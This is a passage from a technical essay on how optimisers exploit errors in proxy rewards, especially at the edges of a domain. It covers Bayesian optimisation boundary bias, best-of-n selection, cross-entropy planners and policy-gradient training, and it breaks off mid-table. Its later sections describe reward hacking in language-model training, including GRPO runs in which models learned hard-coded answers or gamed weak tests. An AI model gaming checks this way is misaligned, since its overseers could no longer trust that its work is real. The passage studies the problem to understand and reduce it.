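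With only one variable, extrapolation may happen to point the right way, but with many variables that becomes unlikely. Ten variables have twenty limits between them. If the slope towards each limit were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance that none rose would be about one in a million. Real slopes aren't independent, but one rising slope is enough to lead the optimiser to a limit. A scorer whose extrapolations are too low as often as too high will therefore still tend to overvalue the inputs it scores highest.

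*Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the change in behaviour often comes with little or no warning. The five-unit network shows how this can happen, because its error was zero at every length anyone could check.

### Bonuses and ceilings that designers add

Designers also alter rewards deliberately, usually to make optimisation work better. A shaping reward gives credit for steps that normally lead towards the goal. The school might add two marks for each source an essay cites, to encourage reading. That could help for the first five sources, but an essay that cites fifty would gain 100 extra marks, whatever its quality.

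Clipping replaces any score above a ceiling with the ceiling, which keeps extreme values from dominating a calculation. This limits the size of an error but doesn't always limit its consequences. If the school clips the network's scores at 100, every essay of 4,400 words or more ties for the top score, well above the score of any good essay. If it clips at 64, the highest average in the data, every essay longer than 800 words ties with the best essay. The second ceiling replaces the rising slope with a flat top like the one that made best-of-n fail so quickly on the dial.

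An exploration term pays the optimiser for trying inputs it knows little about. Its pull towards edges has had the most careful measurement in Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems where each trial is expensive, such as choosing the settings with which to train a neural network. After each trial, the method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every input x a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for the uncertainty of that prediction. A common rule tries next the input with the highest value of

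μ(x) + κσ(x),

where κ sets the strength of exploration. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it is usually largest near the walls of the domain.

### Why uncertainty peaks at the walls

A Gaussian process assumes that the function's values at two inputs are correlated, and that the correlation weakens as the inputs move apart. The formula for this correlation is called the kernel. Each observation therefore reduces uncertainty about the function at nearby inputs. An input in the middle of the domain can have observations on every side, while an input at the boundary has them on only one side.

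A one-dimensional case shows the size of the effect. Let the variance before any observation be 1, let the observations be free of noise, and write **k** for the correlations between the input and the observations and K for those among the observations. The remaining variance is

s² = 1 − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**.

Take an input at a wall whose nearest observation is a distance h away, and let ρ be the correlation over that distance. Then s² = 1 − ρ². Now take an input midway between two observations, each also at distance h. If correlations multiply along a path, the two observations have correlation ρ² with each other, and the formula gives

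s² = 1 − 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²) = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²).

With ρ = 0.8, the variance is 0.36 at the wall and 0.22 in the middle, although the nearest observation is equally close in both cases. More distant observations don't change either figure, because with this kernel they add no information once the nearest observation on each side is known.

The problem gets worse with more dimensions. An input at the corner of a cube has only an eighth as much space around it as an input at the centre. For observations on a regular grid, with a kernel that is a product over the three variables, the same ρ gives a variance of 0.74 at a corner and 0.52 in the middle of a grid cell.

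The formula for s² does not include the observed values, so with a fixed kernel the pattern of uncertainty depends on where the observations lie, as Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026) stress in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*. The bonus would favour the same places whether the function was high or low there.

Bånkestad and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the kernel so that each observation also had mirror images beyond the walls, which partly restores the missing surroundings. A search guided only by variance then chose inputs near the walls less often, and the excess over chance fell by 7 per cent in two dimensions and 28 per cent in six. The explanation predicted a reduction, but most of the excess remained. The researchers attribute this to reflections adding no independent observations.

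In the same work, the average value of the selection rule hardly varied with distance from the boundary across many combinations of dimension and kernel, even when the highest-scoring inputs clustered sharply at particular distances. An optimiser takes the maximum, so a region whose scores vary slightly more can contain most of the highest-scoring inputs without having a higher average.

Bånkestad and colleagues then added the predicted value back in and used the full rule to choose the next trial on a two-variable function, starting from 10,000 different sets of observations. With five observations, 48 per cent of the choices fell near the boundary, compared with about 16 per cent expected by chance. With ten observations the figure was 40 per cent, and with 25 it was 15 per cent. At least on this function, the pull towards the boundary fades once there are enough data to show where the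 good values are.

### What the boundary bias does to a search

Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, asked whether the bias changes which solution a search finds. They built functions with several dips of identical shape, one near a corner, one near a face, one in the interior and, in three or more dimensions, one near an edge. They made one dip deeper than the rest and varied only which dip was deepest. To find it, the search looked for low values, so it subtracted the exploration term instead of adding it.

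In three dimensions, 60 per cent of the first five trials after the starting set fell in the corners, which made up 2.5 per cent of the domain. Only 2 per cent fell in the interior, which made up 35 per cent. The corners' share of these trials was 55 per cent in two dimensions and 72 per cent in four. That share hardly depended on where the deepest dip lay, as we would expect if the exploration term, rather than the function, was responsible.

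The study compared this ordinary rule with three others that reweight the uncertainty term across the domain. The first cancels the expected rise in uncertainty towards the walls, the second spreads purely exploratory trials evenly, and the third favours trials that reduce uncertainty over the whole domain. The table gives the share of three-dimensional runs that reached the neighbourhood of the deepest dip.

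| Location of the deepest dip | Ordinary rule | Reweighted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 83% | 17–33% |
| Edge | 53% | 12–35% |
| Face | 22% | 28–50% |
| Interior | 19% | 50–69% |

Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so differences of about ten points mean little. The reversal between corner and interior is much larger. These runs used a strong exploration term, which changed the chosen input in about half of the rounds. At the weakest exploration setting tested, the differences between the rules were negligible.

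Reaching a corner early did not always help, even when the deepest dip was near one. The ordinary rule tested the exact corners, where the function was still higher than in the dip beside them, and then moved to other corners before refining the best one. In three- and four-dimensional runs, the reweighted rules led early even in this case, but the ordinary rule finished ahead.

The bias also appears on standard problems. On every test function shown in the comparison, and on two simulations of a robot pushing an object, the three reweighted rules led after the first few rounds of trials. On some functions the lead later disappeared, and on one of these, Levy, the ordinary rule finished slightly ahead because its early trials at the boundary had already removed uncertainty that the other rules still had to deal with.

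One of the robot simulations included an angle as a variable. The two ends of its range describe the same physical position, because a full turn returns the robot to its starting orientation. The ordinary rule still placed many trials at the limits of the domain. Some of the edges where an optimiser searches may therefore exist only because of how an engineer wrote down the problem.

A search can be drawn to the corners even when its model is well matched to the function. In *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) tested a search whose kernel exactly matched the process that had generated the function. It still went from corner to corner when it started with little data. To find the optimum of a three-dimensional function, it needed about 94 trials in all when it started from one random observation, about 76 when it started from 16,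 and about 81 when it started from 35. Scattered starting points reduce the uncertainty near the boundary before the search begins, but too many of them waste trials.

Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) corrected for the bias in *Correcting Boundary Over-Exploration Deficiencies in Bayesian Optimization with Virtual Derivative Sign Observations* by assuming that the minimum is not on the boundary. When the search proposes a point within 1 per cent of the domain's width from a boundary, their method skips the trial and gives the model an artificial observation that the function gets worse towards that boundary. When they used it to choose training settings for an image classifier, it found better settings than the standard method. *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) instead rescales the model's uncertainty without changing its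 predictions, and reports better results on every function tested.

An exploration bonus at a corner shrinks once the search tries that corner, because the trial reveals the function's value there and reduces the uncertainty. The search wastes trials, but it can still return the best input it has tried. A fixed reward model isn't corrected in this way, because it gives an overvalued answer the same high score every time. Some defences therefore turn the uncertainty bonus into a penalty.

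### When the extreme is the right answer

Suppose a cart must travel 100 metres along a straight track as quickly as possible, starting and finishing at rest. Its motor and brakes can each change its speed by at most 2 metres per second every second. The fastest plan is full throttle for the first 50 metres and full brake for the rest, which takes 14.1 seconds. The same plan at half force takes 20 seconds.

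No gentler plan can be faster. At each point on the track, the cart's speed cannot exceed the speed that full throttle from the start would have given it, or the highest speed from which full braking would still stop it in time. The plan keeps the cart at the lower of these two speeds throughout, so it covers every metre as quickly as possible. Control engineers call this bang-bang control because the control jumps straight from one limit to the other.

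Simpler problems often have their optimum at an extreme too. If the true reward rises steadily with a variable, it is highest at that variable's upper limit. If a factory earns a fixed profit on each unit of a product, and its limits on labour and materials are also linear, some corner of the set of feasible plans gives the maximum profit.

An optimiser that always avoids edges will miss these solutions. Siivola and colleagues' correction assumes that the minimum is not on the border. When they tested it on functions whose minimum was exactly there, it did slightly worse than the standard method. An adaptive version, which can drop an artificial observation if the search keeps returning to that spot, avoided the loss. Bånkestad and Sjölund's reweighted rules had a larger loss when the deepest dip was near a corner, with a fall from 83 per cent to between 17 and 33 per cent.

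### Telling the causes apart

When an optimiser goes to an edge, an engineer can first check the deliberate bonuses, because those are written down. Setting a bonus to zero and rerunning the search shows whether the bonus was responsible. If the optimiser still goes to the edge, the next step is to measure, at that edge, the quantity the proxy is supposed to predict, and to have someone judge the result as a whole.

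For the essay program, this means giving a 4,400-word essay to the teacher. The network predicts a mark of 100 and the teacher gives 0, so the fault is extrapolation, and a few dozen marked essays of that length would correct much of the error. The recommendation service would pass the same check, because its revenue is as high as the proxy predicts. Complaints would be about diversity and the community, which the proxy never included, so more data on revenue would not help. The cart takes 14.1 seconds, as predicted, and nothing needs fixing if a fast journey is all that anyone wants. With passengers on board, however, full throttle followed by full brake may be intolerable. The same plan, with the same score on the same track, then becomes a case of a missing term.

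An easier test is to fit the scorer several times from different random starting points. Large disagreements at the edge suggest that the scorer is extrapolating there. Agreement is less informative, because straight lines fitted to the essay data would all agree with one another and still be wrong at 1,600 words.

The measurement can also mislead if it comes from the same flawed source as the training data. Suppose the teacher really does favour length and gives the 4,400-word ramble full marks. The program's prediction then looks correct, and adding the mark to its data would only strengthen the error. To reveal the error, someone would have to judge the essay by the standard the school would endorse after careful thought, since the teacher's marks were only a substitute for that standard.

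## Why sampling many candidates and keeping the best finds the edges

Measuring a proxy's error at an edge doesn't show how likely an optimiser is to find that error. Optimisers that sample many candidates and keep the best may be especially likely to find it. They generally score candidates all over the domain, including places a local climber can't reach, and more draws turn up rarer candidates. Choosing the highest score also tends to favour candidates whose scores are too high. But these same properties help a sampler find good solutions, so whether it is especially likely to find the error depends on the details of the proxy and the base distribution.

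### A valley does not stop a sampler

On the tied ramp, a gradient climb from 0.5 can't reach the end of the dial because the score falls before it rises. A random draw can land directly at 0.99, and the program then compares its score with those of the other draws.

*CEM-GD* (Huang, Lale and colleagues, 2021) shows the advantage of sampling many candidates in a planning problem, where a program picks a sequence of movements by predicting where each sequence would lead. An agent had to reach a goal behind a round barrier that pushed it away. The barrier was slightly off-centre, so the route below it was shorter than the route above. The planner sampled some sequences, took the best and improved it with gradient steps. If that best sample went above the barrier, the gradient steps could not move it to the other side. The planner found the shorter route more often when it started with more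 samples.

Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti (2020), in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, found something similar with several hard obstacles. The reward's slope changed abruptly at each obstacle's surface, and a planner that used only gradients got stuck.

In both experiments, there was a better solution on the far side of the valley, and a sampler that could reach it did better. Crossing valleys is dangerous only if the proxy is wrong on the other side. Crossing also becomes harder as the number of variables grows. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues raised the number of dimensions from 2 to 20 in a simpler version of their task, the sampling planner's reward dropped sharply. Each sample gives a planner one number, the total reward, whereas a gradient gives one for every variable.

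### The winner's score is usually too high

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, and with a hundred about 2.5.

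Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof for the general case in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so the error in A's estimate is at least as large as the error in B's. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so the error in B's estimate averages 0. The error in A's estimate therefore averages 0 or more.

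The same thing happens at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* treats best-of-n as an instance of it. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show that the curse can produce large, spurious benefits even when the models are accurate and well specified, the data come from random assignment and the evaluation uses sample splitting. Of the 55 *Management Science* papers they examined, 53 had relied on an evaluation method that is subject to the curse.

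But an option can fall short of its estimate and still be the best one available. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1 instead, the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.07. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), who corrected an error in their original simulation that had made the curse look milder.

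If the proxy's errors have the same spread everywhere, and nothing else distinguishes the candidates in advance, the one with the highest score is still the best bet. Keeping the highest score favours edges in particular only if the errors are larger there. Suppose an ordinary output is worth 1 and the proxy scores it correctly. A hundred untested edge outputs are worth 0 each, and the proxy's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with an average of 0. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, the chance that any edge output outscores the ordinary one is 0.3 per cent. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the chance is 90 per cent. Although the errors average 0 in both cases, keeping the highest score selects for edge outputs that the proxy happens to overrate.

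The chance that an edge output outscores the ordinary one depends heavily on whether the proxy's errors are independent. If the proxy makes the same error on all hundred edge outputs, that chance is only 2.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.5. But when it happens, the whole region outscores the ordinary output, so a single draw from the region is enough to beat it.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior expectation, which pulls the least reliable estimates furthest toward that expectation. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, which is especially hard to answer at an edge, where nobody has data.

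### More draws reach rarer outputs

The formula for best-of-n in terms of ranks shows how the number of draws matters. A draw that outscores a fraction u of the base distribution beats the other n − 1 draws with probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the winner. With Q(u) again as the mean true reward at rank u, the mean true reward of best-of-n is therefore

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

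Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more draw:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n draws all rank below u and the next one ranks above it. It is largest at u = n/(n + 1), which for n = 16 is about 6 per cent from the top of the scores. Whether a seventeenth draw helps therefore depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling near that point.

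Now suppose two proxies have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores. They can give different results only when at least one draw lands in that top fraction, which has probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. If true reward lies between r_min and r_max, then

|V(n) − V′(n)| ≤ (r_max − r_min) · (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) ≤ (r_max − r_min) · nδ.

Gui and colleagues' invisible-tails bound limits how much a defect in the top 0.1 per cent of scores can change the mean true reward. The limit is 1.6 per cent of the true reward's range with 16 draws, 9.5 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000.

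The bound also limits what anyone can learn from a test. If a team tries every number of draws up to 64, a defect in the top 0.001 per cent of scores changes none of its results by more than 0.064 per cent of the range. With 100,000 draws, the selected candidate comes from that defective region 63 per cent of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that no test up to a given number of draws can rule out a decline at higher numbers.

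More draws can also make a search less likely to pick an edge setting. Suppose the flat bonus on the original dial, with its uniform base distribution, lifts the strips to 0.99 instead of 1. Any setting within 0.1 of the centre now outscores them. The search picks an edge setting only if at least one draw lands in a strip and none lands within 0.1 of the centre. The probability of this is 0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ, which rises from 10 per cent with one draw to 27 per cent with six, then falls below 1 per cent by 44. If the bonus lifts the strips to 1, only 0.01 higher, the search picks an edge setting 99 per cent of the time at 44 draws.

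### When ordinary outputs are common and edges are rare

A uniform base distribution makes edges unusually easy to hit. Suppose the draws come from a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the program moves any draw outside the domain to the nearer end. The strips then begin three standard deviations from the centre, and only 0.27 per cent of draws land in them. With the flat bonus at 1, the chance that the best of n draws lies in a strip is 1 − 0.9973ⁿ.

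| Draws | Chance that the edge wins | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.97 |
| 100 | 24% | 0.78 |
| 257 | 50% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 0.14 |

An even chance of reaching the edge takes about 257 draws, compared with seven under the uniform distribution, even though the proxy is the same. Small changes in the spread of the base distribution have a very large effect. A standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the number to ten, and one of 0.2 raises it to about 100,000. It is therefore hard to tell whether a proxy is safe for, say, best-of-16 sampling without knowing how the candidates are distributed.

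### Clipping puts draws exactly on the limit

Moving a draw from outside the domain to the nearest allowed value is called clipping, here applied to inputs rather than scores. The main alternative is truncation, where the program in effect redraws until the value falls inside the domain. Truncation spreads the probability of the outside draws over the allowed values, while clipping puts it all on the two end points, which would otherwise have a probability of exactly zero.

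With a standard deviation of 0.3, about one draw in 1,165 ends up exactly at −1 or 1. The share rises to 4.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.5, and to 32 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.

Clipping can make the tied ramp dangerous. Best-of-n almost never chose the edge with that proxy, because no draw landed exactly on the tip. A clipped draw lands there, and its score of 1 beats every central draw that isn't exactly at 0. With clipping and a standard deviation of 0.5, the edge is more likely than not to be chosen after 15 draws. If the program truncates instead, more draws make the edge less likely to be chosen, as before.

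*Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues, 2020) replaces truncation with clipping in a robot planner because clipping "allows to sample maximal actions more frequently". This makes sense for a robot that sometimes needs full force, like the cart that had to cover 100 metres as fast as possible. But the paper compares the parts of its method using an exact simulator, where an extreme action that scores well really is good, so the comparisons don't show how clipping performs with a proxy that overvalues extremes.

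They also describe an earlier planner that takes the opposite approach. It only draws samples within two standard deviations of the mean, and it keeps the standard deviation below half the distance from the mean to the nearest limit, so samples can approach a limit but never pile up there.

### What the errors look like far out

If the proxy is the true reward plus an independent random error, the result of keeping the best of very many samples depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

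Suppose half of all outputs are good and worth 1, and half are bad and worth 0. An output that scores s is either good with an error of s − 1 or bad with an error of s. The table gives the probability that it is good.

| Distribution of errors | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, density proportional to 1/t³ | 77% | 66% | 58% |
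| Normal, standard deviation 1 if good and 1.5 if bad | 60% | 12% | under 0.1% |

When errors are normally distributed, an error of 5 is much less likely than an error of 4, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good output. Gui and colleagues prove that, in this case, mean true reward never falls as n grows and approaches the highest possible value. It does so slowly because the winning score grows only in proportion to the square root of log n.

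A Laplace distribution falls off exponentially, so each extra unit of error is less likely by the same factor. Beyond a certain point, a higher score is therefore no stronger evidence of high true reward, and true reward levels off above its average but below its maximum.

With a power law, or any similarly heavy-tailed error distribution, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and with enough draws the selected candidate's mean true reward returns to the base distribution's average. If a finite number of draws beats a random choice, there is also a best finite number. For errors that follow Student's t, a standard heavy-tailed family, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number is 11 with three degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 with five. The scale of the errors makes little difference to these figures.

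Mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into normal ones eventually produces the same return to the average. The invisible-tails bound implies that halving that share roughly doubles the number of draws over which nobody could notice the heavy-tailed errors.

The last row of the table seems to be the closest to an edge bonus. Its errors are all normally distributed with mean zero, but they vary more for bad outputs. Far enough into the upper tail of scores, bad outputs therefore outnumber good ones, however large the difference in quality. As n grows, the true reward of the best-of-n pick approaches that of the outputs with the noisiest scores, which may be worse than a random choice. Yano and colleagues also find that normal errors can produce reward hacking when incorrect answers vary more in score than correct ones.

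This failure may appear only after many draws. In the table's example, only about one output in 4,300 scores above 5. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, true reward ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 and averaged 0. When noise was largest for bad outputs, mean true reward clearly declined within 512 draws in four of six settings. The largest drop was 1.94, which left best-of-n worse than choosing at random. The proxy ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly in one of those four settings.

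Real scorers are plausibly noisiest on bad outputs, since many bad outputs are unlike anything in the training data. This isn't inevitable, because bland mistakes can be both bad and familiar. When Gui and colleagues tested real reward models, they found such failures to be rare.

The independent-error results apply less directly to edges. The discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that the paper assumed independence because it studied regressional Goodhart, and earlier work had already dealt with the extremal kind. On the dial, by contrast, the settings with the largest errors are the worst ones, and the proxy's scores are capped, so they have no unbounded tail. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats a bounded proxy as heavy-tailed if much of the base distribution scores close to the maximum. That measures how easily a sampler can reach the top scores, but someone still has to check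 whether those outputs are good.

### How the number of variables changes the odds

If a point is drawn uniformly from a ten-variable cube, the chance that at least one variable lies in the outermost tenth of its range is 65 per cent, by the earlier formula, 1 − 0.9ᵈ. With fifty variables, the chance is 99.5 per cent. If one extreme variable is enough to earn a large bonus, almost any draw from the fifty-variable cube will earn it.

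The effect is less extreme when the base distribution is more concentrated. If each of the fifty variables is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, as on the dial, the chance that at least one reaches its strip is 12.6 per cent, compared with 0.27 per cent for a single variable. Six draws then give a better than even chance of finding a candidate with at least one variable in its strip, whereas the single dial needed 257 draws.

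Best-of-n is much less likely to find the bonus if it requires several variables to be extreme together. In the uniform cube, three particular variables are all in their outer tenth in one draw out of 1,000, so it takes about 693 draws to have an even chance of this happening. If ten variables must all be extreme, the chance is one in ten billion per draw, and an even chance takes about seven billion draws. Best-of-n would practically never find that corner, even if it had the highest score in the domain.

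A proxy that adds up many small bonuses is also hard for a sampler to exploit. Suppose a machine has fifty dials, each with the flat bonus and set uniformly at random, and the proxy is the sum of their scores. A single draw puts about five dials in their bonus strips. The best of 100 draws has about seven there, and the average true reward per dial rises from 0.67 to about 0.71. With a single dial, best-of-100 gave a true reward of 0.10. With fifty, the sampler has to choose among 100 random settings of the whole machine, none of which earns the bonus on most dials.

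Gradient ascent on the fifty dials would do much better, at 0.91 per dial, because it adjusts each dial separately. But if the strips had ramps, about five of the fifty dials would start in a strip and move to an end of their range.

### How the cross-entropy method can move to an edge

Many planners use the cross-entropy method, a more efficient sampler than best-of-n. It was developed in the 1990s to estimate the probabilities of rare events.

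1. Choose a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each variable.
2. Draw N candidates from the corresponding normal distributions.
3. Score every candidate and keep the K best, called the elites.
4. Replace μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of the elites, or move them part of the way there.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then return either the final mean or the best candidate seen.

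*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that samples N = 300 candidates per round and keeps the best K = 30. It runs for 30 rounds, so one plan takes 9,000 candidates. Each round samples from a distribution fitted to the previous round's elites, so the method can reach regions that its starting distribution would almost never have sampled.

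Suppose only the right-hand strip of the dial gets the flat bonus, and the search starts at μ = 0 and σ = 0.5 with clipped draws. In the first round, about 11 of the 300 candidates land in the strip and score 1. The other 19 elites lie within about 0.04 of the centre. The elites therefore have a mean of about 0.36, between the two groups, and a standard deviation of about 0.47.

In the second round, about 38 candidates land in the strip, more than enough to fill all 30 places. The new mean is 0.98 and the new standard deviation is about 0.03. After two rounds, the search is centred on the edge, where the true reward is less than 0.05, and it has almost no chance of leaving in later rounds.

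If the search starts at σ = 0.3 instead, on average only 0.4 of the 300 candidates land in the strip. If one does, the refitted mean is about 0.03 and the refitted standard deviation is about 0.17. Fewer than one candidate in a million then reaches the strip in the next round, so the search goes back to the centre. Best-of-300 from the starting distribution returns an edge setting a third of the time.

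The refitting seems to have a tipping point. It tends to discard isolated edge hits but turns a cluster of them into a new centre for the search. With four edge hits among the 30 elites, the next round produces about three on average. With six, the next round produces about ten, and the round after that about 30.

This protection depends on returning the mean. If the program instead returns the best candidate seen in any round, one early hit on a flat bonus may be enough to defeat it. Huang and colleagues use the best sampled sequence, as do Pinneri and colleagues, who reasonably object that the usual method executes a mean it has not scored. They add the mean to the last round's candidates, so it is still used if it scores highest.

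### Evidence from planning with learned models

Robot planners often search with a learned model that predicts what each action will do. The reward predicted for a plan is the proxy, and the reward from carrying it out is the true reward. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports that such models frequently overestimated the reward of the plans that planners chose, while an exact model did not. One planner found actions that its model predicted would let a humanoid robot float in mid-air. Another, which had to get a ball into a cup, tried to pass it through the bottom of the cup. Combining several learned models wasn't enough to prevent this. These searches clearly exploited the proxy's errors, but the errors were worst near sudden changes, such as contact between two objects, and not necessarily at the limits of any variable.

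Yin and colleagues measured how often plans left the range of the training data. In one of their tasks, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and the planner scores each plan by the predicted distance between the final scene and the goal. They compared a cross-entropy planner, which returns the mean of its elites, with a related planner that returns its single best candidate. Both held each sampled action for five time steps.

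Over 24 tasks, 35.4 per cent of the five-step movements in the single-candidate plans fell outside the training range, compared with 0.7 per cent in the cross-entropy plans, which used the mean of the elites. The single-candidate planner succeeded 6 times and the cross-entropy planner 21 times. The single-candidate plans also did much worse than the learned model predicted, with a median distance score of 0.535, four times the predicted 0.132. The cross-entropy plans reached 0.081, close to the predicted 0.075.

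This is good evidence that keeping the single best candidate can lead a search out of the range where its proxy is reliable. But the two planners also update their sampling distributions differently, which may explain part of the gap. The effect of holding each action also varied by task, and on two navigation tasks it made the single-candidate planner more successful.

Other results in the same work suggest that a wider search is not generally worse. The standard cross-entropy planner samples each of five consecutive actions independently, so the actions tend to cancel out and the overall movement is usually small. In the first round, holding one sampled action for all five steps raised the chance of a movement as large as is typical in the training data from 4.7 to 37 per cent. Across nine combinations of model and task, failures fell from 135 to 61 out of 1,188 attempts. The improvement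 disappeared when Yin and colleagues repeated the test on one of the models with held actions but smaller starting movements.

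## Whether gradient-based training is safer

Language-model training changes the model, usually by following a gradient, whereas the robot planners choose actions without changing any model. Some results suggest that gradient-based training makes rare errors in a reward less dangerous, but others suggest the opposite.

Part of the disagreement arises because "gradient" refers to two different methods. Local gradient ascent needs the slope of the proxy, whereas policy-gradient training needs only the scores of sampled outputs. Like other sampling methods, policy-gradient training therefore draws candidates and favours those with high scores.

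### Why policy gradients neglect rare errors

The best theoretical case for policy gradients comes from Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Their result concerns softmax policies, which give each output y a number called a logit and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that number. In the simplest case, where no two outputs share features, training changes the logit of y at the rate

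π(y) · (R̂(y) − V),

where π(y) is the output's current probability and V is the policy's current average proxy reward. The bracket measures how much better than average the output scores. The factor π(y) is there because expected reward weights each output by its probability, so a small change to the logit of an output that almost never occurs hardly affects the average. If two outputs have the same score and one is a hundred times rarer, its logit rises a hundred times more slowly.

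A rare error in the proxy reward has little influence on training at first, even if training uses the exact gradient, which takes every output into account instead of relying on a sample.

Shang and colleagues' Proposition 2 turns this into a guarantee. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set Z of outputs, and by at most Δ. Train two copies of the same starting policy π₀, one on each reward. If

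π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

then up to training time T, the two policies never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of outputs. B is the length of the longest feature vector. For small steps, T is roughly the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

The exponential in the condition makes the guarantee short-lived. If Δ = 1, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, and the overvalued outputs start with 0.27 per cent of the probability, like the dial's strips under the normal base distribution, the guarantee lasts until T = 0.2. In that time, a policy that began with even odds between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0 would raise the probability of the better answer only to about 52.5 per cent. For the guarantee to last until T = 1, the overvalued outputs would have to start with less than a millionth of the probability.

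The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the actual protection may last longer. We can calculate how long in a case with two outputs, where a rare exploit has proxy reward 1 and the other output has 0. The formula for the logits implies that the exploit's probability p grows at a rate of 2p²(1 − p)², which we can integrate exactly.

| Starting probability of the exploit | Training time until it reaches 50% | Draws for best-of-n to return it half the time |
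|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 6,931 |

Training time and draws are different units, so the two columns can be compared only by how their values change from row to row. In both columns, an exploit that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to find. The policy gradient takes a long time to find the exploit, but so does best-of-n.

A common output that scores well can keep policy gradient training away from an exploit for longer. Shang and colleagues also prove that if the highest-scoring output is rare enough and a more common one scores fairly well, training can first put nearly all its probability on the more common output and stay there for an arbitrarily long time. They tested this with a reward of 1 for the top output, 0.8 for a middling output and −1 for everything else, and training stalled on the middling output. They treat the delay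 as a problem because the top output in their example is the one the designer wants. The same mathematics applies if the top output is an exploit, but then the delay is welcome.

The theory assumes a linear softmax policy, exact gradients and a single prompt. In an experiment from the same work, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked how well different measures of a reward model's accuracy predicted the results. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently improve the predictions, which is a reason for caution about how much rare outputs explain in practice.

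### How a rare exploit becomes routine

Much current training on mathematics and code uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because of this division, the rarity of an exploit gives less protection against the model learning it.

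Suppose one answer in a group of G uses an exploit and gets a reward of 1, while the others all get 0. Dividing by the group's standard deviation raises the exploit's advantage from slightly less than 1 to √(G − 1). This makes the pull towards a rare exploit about four times as strong with 16 answers per prompt, and about eight times as strong with 64. The effect is smaller if other answers also get full marks.

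In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) observed an effect of group size in the same direction. They ran GRPO 325 times on programming problems whose tests had deliberate loopholes, so that a program could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by passing a weaker check, such as a test function the model had written itself. They recorded when at least half of the sampled programs were hacks. Raising the number of answers per prompt could make this happen earlier, which they attribute to a better chance of discovering a hack that starts out rare.

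The starting rate of hacking did not determine when hacking took over. One model with a higher starting rate took longer to reach the halfway point than a model with a lower one. In the environment where programs could pass by satisfying only a few visible examples, most of the early programs that did so were simply wrong attempts. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training. These runs don't contradict Proposition 2, which covers only a limited training time, but they clearly went beyond the period in which a rare error stays harmless.

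### Following the reward's own slope

Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Because the reward model is a neural network, engineers can compute how each pixel affects the score and use that information to train the generator. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, suggested that methods with this direct access to the reward's gradient are more prone to reward hacking.

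Researchers compared five ways of training the same generator on a reward model called ImageReward, then asked people which pictures they preferred. The untrained generator scored 0.17.

| Method | How it uses the reward | ImageReward score | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
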